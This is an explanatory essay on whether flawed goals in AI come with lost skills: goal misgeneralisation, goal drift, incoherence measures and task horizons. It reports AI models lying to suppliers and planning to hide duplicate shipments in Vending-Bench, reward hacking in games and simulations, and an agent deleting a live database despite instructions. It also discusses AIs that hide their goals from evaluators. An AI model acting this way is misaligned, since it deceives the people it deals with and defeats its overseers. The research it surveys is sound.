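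The distinction between harm and control also affects which safeguards are useful. Refusing to give AIs property, money or authority would make a lasting takeover harder, but it would do little to prevent harm by the agent that runs the grid, whose owners gave it control of the software as part of its job.

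## Whether a wrong goal comes with lost abilities

Richard Loosemore expected an AI that badly misread its goal to misread much else too, which would leave it too weak to do great harm. If trained systems work that way, flaws in goals and flaws in skill should appear together, and there would be much more reason for reassurance. Researchers began testing this in 2021 with agents that play simple video games.

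### Running past the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and only the coin earned a reward. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The obstacles changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the end.

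For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still made its way past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often missed the coin and went on to the end of the level, where there was no longer anything to collect.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it almost as often, in 55.50% of levels. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and tried making the coin invisible. The agent's average score hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by chance on its way past.

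A score therefore doesn't distinguish a skilled agent with the wrong goal from one with almost no skill, so somebody has to look at what the agent does. Koch and colleagues counted a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure if it reached the end of the level without getting the coin, since it still had the skills to finish the level.

They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. Even at 2%, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often, and higher percentages reduced this further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Varying the coin's position is an easy fix for anyone who already knows that the position matters.

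The training levels explain why the skill survived and the goal did not. The agent had to get past obstacles in 100,000 levels, but it never had to tell the coin apart from the end of the level. This can happen even if goals are not generally more fragile than skills. Koch and colleagues think real training will usually be similar, because developers need variety to teach robust skills, and complex environments nearly always contain something that correlates with the reward but is not the reward itself.

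### Goals that are barely goals

The same researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Another agent learned to find a yellow gem, and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so its choice depended on which features the network learned more readily.

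In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had, and kept trying for the rest of the game while chests remained unopened.

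Loosemore could fairly cite those pictures, because they show an agent that had learned to value the wrong thing and behaved uselessly as a result, as he expected. But this happened only occasionally, and most of the time the agent collected its surplus keys quite efficiently.

These agents also have less purpose than they appear to. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another that estimated how much reward would follow. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Koch and colleagues then let the character pass through the end wall. An agent seeking the place with the highest estimate would have stopped at the end of the level, but this one ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times. Its "goal" was closer to a habit of moving right, combined with skill at not getting killed. People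 who fear competent AIs with wrong goals have in mind a system that finds new ways to achieve its goal, and nothing in CoinRun demonstrates that.

### One agent that failed in both ways

A clearer comparison comes from a three-dimensional world where an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. Shah and colleagues explain that in training the agent often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner.

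When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent broke down, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they left the view alone and replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and lost more and more reward, even though it could observe each loss. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, far more than the agent got by following its partner.

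Whether this agent's skill and goal failed together depended on what changed. It lost the skill when its vision was altered, but with a different partner it kept the skill and pursued the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues count a system as having a wrong goal, rather than too little skill, only if it could still do the intended task, perhaps after a little tuning. They found such a case in Gopher, a large language model. They showed it ten worked examples of a computer helping a user to evaluate sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. Every sum had two unknowns, and the computer asked for the value of each before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked the user, "What's 6?" When the user replied that 6 was 6, it answered 8.

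Gopher could add 6 and 2, so it hadn't lost the skill. Its instructions also told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. But all ten examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question first" just as well. The mistake is harmless and looks stupid, but how foolish a mistake looks is a poor guide to an AI's skill.

Examples from ordinary use are harder to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave a user detailed advice on shoplifting even though its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. It may have learned to answer every question informatively because it had seen few harmful questions in training. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the model correctly learned what the ratings rewarded and the error was in the ratings.

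### When training can't separate two goals

Shah and colleagues also describe an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of its user, Alice. It scores each flight by adding up the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, each multiplied by a weight. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, so it favours expensive night flights. The table shows how this can happen. Its last two rows are an illustration that isn't from the paper.

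| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night? | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First booking: Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Alternative | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking: Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Alternative | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Alternative | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| New booking: cheap day flight | 5 | 0 | No | −5 | 5 |
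| New booking: expensive night flight | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Alice took the only non-stop flight on offer in both of her past bookings, so both sets of weights rank her choice first each time. The assistant has a perfect record until it has to choose between two non-stop flights, and then it books the one she would hate. Its arithmetic is correct, and a faster computer would give the same result. One past booking in which Alice picked the cheaper of two non-stop day flights would have corrected the weight it gives to cost.

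Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call training ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. Suppose also that in some new situation whatever is best for one goal is very poor for the other, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training. The method may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal as well as possible in the new situation.

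The proof shows that an AI can have perfect skill and a wrong goal, but not how likely that is. Real training methods favour some goals over others, as the agent that chased the yellow star demonstrates, and a method that favoured the intended goal might seldom produce a wrong one. "Perfect" also means choosing the best behaviour in every training situation, which real systems rarely do.

A companion result in the same paper gives more reason to doubt that skill will bring the right goal with it. Friedl and colleagues imagine an engineer who trains an AI to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer's verdicts are always right in training, the AI may learn either to judge the code or to predict the engineer's verdicts, and nobody can tell which. But if the engineer makes mistakes that follow a pattern, every fully capable AI will predict the engineer's verdicts, including the mistakes,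 because this earns the most reward. An AI too weak to work out the pattern might give more honest answers.

### What small agents leave open

CoinRun and similar examples show that an agent can learn a wrong goal and keep its skills, but not how often this happens in large models. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to display the problem, so the examples give little information about how likely it is. They would like someone to vary the features that stay fixed in training, one at a time, count how many lead to a wrong goal, and check whether larger systems do better.

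The design of the experiments also made the agents' skills more likely to survive. Koch and colleagues moved the coin but left the enemies, obstacles and physics of the game unchanged, so the agent's abilities were not tested in a new way. Outside a laboratory, many things change at once, and a coding agent may fail at unfamiliar tools before anyone discovers what it was aiming for. On a small scale, skill also failed first when the view of the spheres was turned upside down.

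A model's size may matter too. The CoinRun agent began with no knowledge, whereas a large language model has read about coins in video games and would probably guess that players are supposed to collect them. Koch and colleagues expected larger networks to be less prone to the problem where the intended reward is hard to predict. But reading can't remove every ambiguity. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it knows that she would rather have a video call, but it persuades her to go to a restaurant anyway. Developers can't vary everything about the world in which they train a system.

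### Shopping agents under pressure

Current agents usually receive their goals as written instructions, so researchers can test whether an agent follows an instruction when its surroundings favour something else. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that shop for a user through a web browser. They built nine marketplaces modelled on real ones, and 52 tasks with about 70 products each. A request might ask for the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. In every task, exactly one product met all the requirements and was best on every preference the user stated.

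Each agent faced every task in two versions of the marketplace. One was neutral, and the other used eight common sales tactics to promote randomly chosen products, which never included the right one. For example, it put sponsored products at the top, revealed part of the price late, selected extras in advance and warned that stock was low. All the information was true, and the products and prices were the same in both versions.

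Across five models from different companies and research groups, agents bought the right product in 78.6% of attempts in the neutral marketplaces and 17.3% in the others. Purchases of the promoted products rose from 1.3% of attempts to 62.8% and made up about three-quarters of the failures, so the agents did not simply become erratic.

The researchers tested more models on the 20 tasks in their general store, with the sales tactics switched on. The last column covers agents that bought another product or nothing. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts.

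| OpenAI model and reasoning effort | Right product | Promoted product | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 0.0% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5, low | 11.7% | 80.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 48.3% | 48.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 0.0% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 51.7% | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 90.0% | 8.3% | 1.7% |

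The best results give the reassuring view some support. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 51.7% to 90.0% with more reasoning, so the extra effort made it both a better shopper and more faithful to its user. But it still fell short of its result in the neutral store, where it bought the right product every time at low effort.

Of the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Luna was bad at the job but bought hardly any promoted products, so its failures came mostly from incompetence. Terra, which is more capable, bought promoted products three times out of four. Becoming more skilled can therefore make an agent easier to exploit before further improvement makes it harder to exploit. The pattern isn't universal, since the smallest version of GPT-5 was both weak and very easy to steer.

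The tactics also steered some models much more easily than others of similar skill. Li and colleagues scored each purchase from 0 to 1 for how well it served the user. In the neutral marketplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort averaged 0.928 and xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 0.914. Under pressure, Sol bought a promoted product in 33.3% of attempts and Grok in 91.7%. If faithfulness to the user came automatically with shopping skill, those two rates should have been close.

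It is less clear that the agents had adopted the marketplace's goal. Many seem to have kept trying to serve the user but done it badly. They stopped searching too early, mistook the advertised price for the full price, or invented priorities. In one test, the researchers listed two preferences the user cared about equally, such as low weight and long battery life. In 45 of 50 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol bought whichever of the products it had looked at was best for the first preference. When the researchers reversed the order, it switched to the other preference in 41 of 50.

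The researchers also built a harder store with 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the right product in 90% of attempts when the store was neutral and in none of 50 when the store used the tactics. These pushed the right product further down, which made the search longer, but the model stopped on the first page every time. Li and colleagues then had it write the user's request down as a fixed specification before browsing, and gave it a tool for checking, before it paid, whether it had searched enough. Its success rate rose to 80%. When they only advised it to do these things, without the specification or the tool, the rate was 13.3%. By Shah and colleagues' test, the model had the ability all along, but the store's design kept the model from using it.

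These results come from a stress test that used eight tactics at once, though sponsored placement alone cut Sol's success in the general store from 100% to 63.3%. They also involve a goal that a user had just typed. A goal an agent learned over months of training might be much harder to dislodge, whether the goal is good or bad.

### Goals that drift during a long job

Agents can also drift from an instruction gradually. *Technical Report* (2025) measured this "goal drift" in language-model agents when their environment contained a competing goal, or after they had spent time pursuing a different goal as a step toward the original one. The tests ran to more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. All the agents drifted more when the task was long, required adaptation and put them under pressure to change course, and agents of different capability differed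 greatly in how well they kept to the goal.

Further experiments in the same evaluation suggested that imitation was part of the cause. The longer the record of an agent's work became, the more readily the agent continued whatever pattern it found there. An agent that drifts for this reason has lost track of its original goal rather than deliberately adopted a rival one. This is closer to a failure of skill, although the agent's actions may look like the pursuit of a new goal.

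By March 2026, newer models could largely resist direct pressure to abandon a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put them in charge of a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise its profits, and most kept to that goal when something in the simulation pushed them toward another. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, many of the stronger models continued in the same wrong direction. They had received no new training in between, so the same model could keep a goal in one setting and lose it in another. A company that uses a cheap model to start a job and a better one to finish it could easily run into this problem.

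How well a model prioritized more authoritative instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would drift from its goal. A model that follows instructions in a short test can apparently still drift during a long task.

The improvement between 2025 and 2026 supports the reassuring view only if the goal is good. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents which resist drift raise concerns of their own. Most obviously, an agent with a wrong goal would keep it just as firmly, and might resist the people who tried to correct it.

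### Superhuman skill with a hole in it

Programs that play the board game Go had already shown that a highly skilled system can have a serious weakness. KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it, and the opponent won more than 97% of its games. The opponent was otherwise a poor player that human amateurs could beat. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned this method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

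Defences have helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained KataGo on positions that contained the trap, trained it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and switched to a different type of neural network. Some of these measures stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

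KataGo's goal was always to win, so its losses are evidence about how skills fail, not about whether goals do. The case gives some hope to people who expect dangerous AIs to have serious weaknesses, because it shows that a system can be superhuman in general and helpless against one unusual strategy. But KataGo kept beating everyone who didn't know the trick. Similarly, an AI with a gap in its understanding of people might still be excellent at breaking into computers.

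Finding KataGo's weakness also took a program built for the purpose, which could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as it needed. Developers can search for an AI's weaknesses in the same way before they release it, but a hospital whose network is already under attack can't. The hospital can exploit a weakness in the attacker only if someone has already found it.

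## Whether failures become less coherent as models improve and tasks lengthen

Unlike KataGo, which fell for the same trap repeatedly, language models often fail in a different way each time. An agent that attempts the same job three times may delete the wrong file, then misread its instructions, then do everything correctly. If capable AIs mostly fail like this, an AI with a flawed objective might never pursue it steadily enough to cause a catastrophe.

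In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. He doubted the usual assumption in stories about a paperclip-making AI, that a very intelligent machine would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or organisation does. His reason was that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly sabotage themselves. Loosemore had thought that an AI at odds with its own purpose would be too defective to become powerful, but Sohl-Dickstein expects inconsistency even from very capable AIs.

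He tested the idea with a small survey of acquaintances who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them made a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and a different six ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal could explain each one's behaviour. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

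Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he suggested that people may find a clever animal's reasons harder to follow. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people don't understand. He also noted that an entity could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. An AI that has ten times another's ability but wastes half of it can still apply five times as much. But he thought incoherent AIs would be less likely to surprise people, since their incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development.

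### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues replaced the survey with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split their error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. The researchers define error incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

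Error incoherence = Variance / Error

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its errors have no consistent direction.

For multiple-choice questions, each attempt produces a set of probabilities *f* over the possible answers. The researchers average these sets into f̄ by averaging their logarithms and rescaling. They then use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Squared bias is D(*y* ‖ f̄), where *y* is the right answer, and variance is the average of D(f̄ ‖ *f*) over all attempts. Two other ways of splitting the error into bias and variance gave similar results.

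The measure describes what a model's errors are like and leaves out how many there are. An invented example makes the difference plain:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Newer model | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

The newer model's error incoherence is twice the older model's, but its answers vary much less. Incoherence rose only because squared bias shrank faster than variance.

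### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now old. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about risky behaviour, such as how a model would respond if someone planned to disconnect it. For the repairs, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed.

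In every setting, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Both groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent.

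By contrast, deliberately giving a model more room to reason improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the extra room probably helps a model backtrack and correct itself. A model that happens to reason for an unusually long time may instead be struggling.

Model size had no consistent effect on how coherent the errors were. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were less coherent, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

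They also trained small networks of their own to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was

f(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

which is shaped like a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at *b*. The networks learned from many examples of an optimiser's steps, then had to make the whole journey using their own predictions. Bias here measures how far from *b* they ended up on average, and variance measures how widely their end points scattered.

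Larger networks made less of both kinds of error, but bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to act coherently over a long series of steps. If powerful AIs developed in the same order, they would have the right goal before they were skilled enough to pursue it reliably, which is the reverse of what Soares fears.

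### Objections to the measure

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that it switches between a technical meaning of "incoherent" and the ordinary one. Suppose a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent in the technical sense, even though it rarely errs. RobertM asked why incoherence of this kind should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. By the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

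One of the researchers conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The team revised its blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

Another member of the team defended the measure itself. They argued that if RobertM's hypothetical model did pursue a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would vary between copies and over time, which would put people in a much better position. This is a reasonable point about large schemes, since copies with different goals would get in each other's way, but it is less reassuring about a single destructive act.

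RobertM also thought the evidence on model size tended to go against the paper's emphasis. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, error incoherence fell as size increased in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The team's defender replied that the relationship with size is complex, while the one with task length is extremely robust. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues reasonably call the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent".

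Another problem with using the imitation optimiser as evidence about goals is that its bias came from a lack of skill. RobertM pointed out that the smaller networks missed the lowest point because they could not reach it, and nothing suggests that they were aiming somewhere else. The rapid fall in bias is therefore little evidence of how quickly a wrong goal would disappear.

The two sides also expected different things from AIs that deliberately hide their goals. The team's defender expected such an AI to show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. In a separate reply to the commenter David Johnston, RobertM wrote that such AIs could look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring them. RobertM's view is more convincing because bias can appear only when the AI acts on its goal.

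Johnston gave a better reason to take the measure seriously, which is that a skilled AI with a definite wrong goal would rarely have cause to act at random, so its failures should resemble one another. The CoinRun agent's failures did, since it ran on through the end wall all 114 times. If capable models fail in varied ways instead, that is some evidence that they don't combine great skill with a fixed wrong goal. Johnston considered this evidence extremely weak, though, and another commenter noted that the best strategy in many competitive games is to randomise.

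A critic on LessWrong disputes what the finding that longer attempts fail less coherently shows about AI. The critic accepts the correlation but suggests that it reflects the questions rather than the models. A short argument may make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long one can be built for almost any of them, so answers from long attempts would vary more whoever was answering. The correlation may still be enough to predict how agents will fail on long jobs, but it is a weaker basis for predicting the behavior of much more capable systems.

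### When the score itself is wrong

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. One is the gap between what a model does on average and what its training objective rewards. The other is the gap between the training objective and what its designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments because each task had a well-defined correct result.

Their experiments therefore did not test AIs with flawed objectives. The researchers worry that when the objective is badly specified, the second gap will come to make up most of the error as models improve, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one.

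Suppose the newer model in the earlier example has learned from a faulty score, which adds 0.10 to its squared bias. Its squared bias is now 0.104 and its variance is still 0.016, so its error incoherence falls from 0.8 to about 0.13. If further progress removed every other error, only this 0.10 of squared bias would remain, and the model would make the same mistake every time.

Hägele and colleagues draw much the same conclusion in the blog post. They argue that if capable AIs are more likely to be incoherent than to pursue an unintended goal coherently, people should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training goals. They also expect accidents, and give the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down.

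### How long a task an AI can finish

A model can't do much damage through a long plan if it never finishes one, whatever its mix of systematic and random errors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses time horizons to measure the length of tasks that models can complete. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt every task about eight times, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

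These horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. The older figures are more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

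METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

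METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the hot mess theory, because a model that undermined itself more as it improved would not keep finishing longer tasks. It is compatible with the measurements of Hägele and colleagues, because a model's remaining errors can become more scattered even as it makes fewer of them and the task length at which it usually fails increases.

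Half the time is a low standard, however. If METR's curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

then *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Take a horizon of 40 hours and, purely for illustration, a β of 1:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 4.4 hours |
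| 99% | 24 minutes |

A flatter curve would widen the gap further. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that METR's 80% horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons, though they grow at a similar rate. He adds that even the 80% figures overstate the models' abilities, because METR can score every task automatically, no other agents interfere, and few tasks penalize a single mistake.

Results from real work support him. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people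 at scoring philosophical arguments.

An AI could therefore become dangerous first at tasks where success is easy to check. In this respect, breaking into a computer resembles METR's tasks more than choosing a research direction does, because an intruder normally knows whether it got in.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A horizon gives an average over many attempts, so it doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers scored the consistency of each task's outcomes as

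(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, with larger gains on the customer service tasks than on the others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a model that fails all five attempts at a task scores 1, the same as a model that passes all five.

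This independently supports the view that scattered failures persist as models improve, and it comes from newer models than Hägele and colleagues tested. But recent models were more reliable in other ways, judging their own chances of success more accurately and breaking the customer service rules less often. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent and still pursue goals its user doesn't share.

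Inconsistency can itself be dangerous. For example, an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent with that much access doesn't need a coherent goal to cause serious damage, and the damage grows with the importance of the systems it runs.

### A simulated year in business

Long simulations show whether an agent stays coherent over thousands of steps. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, under instructions that only the final bank balance counts. It must find suppliers, negotiate prices, restock the machine and handle refunds, while some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

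In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, as Futurism reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September, GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the average final balances of three newer models with those of their predecessors:

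| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, so progress isn't uniform. But the top models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. An agent that became completely confused on long tasks could not have done this.

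Some of their misconduct was consistent too. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote in its notes that its policy should be to hide them. A written policy can make an agent more consistent from month to month, whether or not the policy is honest. The lies also served the goal in the instructions, so they were not random lapses. But lying wasn't necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

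AIs have had more trouble winning real customers than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. Of the 15 businesses on its page, ten had made no sales, none had made more than four, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Many new businesses run by people also lose money, so this is weak evidence of incoherence. But it does suggest that success in a simulated market carries over poorly to a real one.

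### Retries and checking

An unreliable system may still finish a long job if it can try again. Suppose an agent has an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt. In five attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, but only an 8% chance of succeeding every time. If it instead solves the same 60% of tasks every time and fails the rest, retrying doesn't help. Retrying helps with errors that vary between attempts, and this variation is what makes a model's errors incoherent.

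Hägele and colleagues demonstrated a version of this by averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the invented example, averaging 16 answers from the newer model would cut its variance from 0.016 to 0.001 and its error incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2. Most of the remaining error would come from mistakes the model makes every time.

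Checking can do something similar on long jobs. In this illustrative calculation, an agent works in one-hour steps, has a 1.7% chance of a ruinous error at each step, and can redo any step that fails a check. The check catches 90% of errors. In the last row, half the errors are of a kind that the agent repeats every time it retries the step.

| | 40-hour job | 200-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 50% | 3% |
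| Checking, errors vary | 93% | 71% |
| Checking, half the errors repeat | 69% | 15% |

If most of a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, a decent check can make it fairly dependable on a five-week job where it would otherwise be nearly useless. Developers have a strong incentive to build such checks, which greatly helped one of the shopping agents described earlier. High error incoherence is therefore poor protection against a competent AI with a wrong goal.

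Checks have limits, though. In *Failure as a Process*, agents that tried and failed to recover from a mistake mostly made no real progress. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent often can't start again because it can't undo what it has done. A check is also a kind of score, so if it accepts work that only looks right, an agent that keeps trying will eventually find something that passes and end up reliably doing what the check rewards.

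An AI would need to be more reliable to cause some harms than others. Stealing a password may take only one success in many tries. Keeping control of a country against resistance would require an AI to avoid serious mistakes for months or years. Failed attempts can also leave traces, so an erratic intruder gives defenders more chances to notice it than a skilful one.

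## Whether AIs that cheat their objectives stay harmless

An agent that passes its checks by cheating needn't be dangerous if it stops there, as the Lebowski theorem predicts it will. By 2026, researchers had considerable evidence about when AIs begin to cheat and how far they go.

### Cheating comes early

AIs were cheating long before they had any dangerous capability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that played a boat-racing game about ten years ago. The agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the agent had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have known it was cheating.

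Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for the simulations described earlier. Under five of them, larger networks served the designers' real aim less well than smaller ones did. In four of those five cases, the change was sudden.

The clearest case involves a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone, but they rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks kept the car stopped on the slip road, which raised the average speed because cars already on the motorway far outnumbered those waiting to join. This changed the traffic itself rather than the speed measurements, so it harmed the passengers in the stopped car, who never got onto the motorway.

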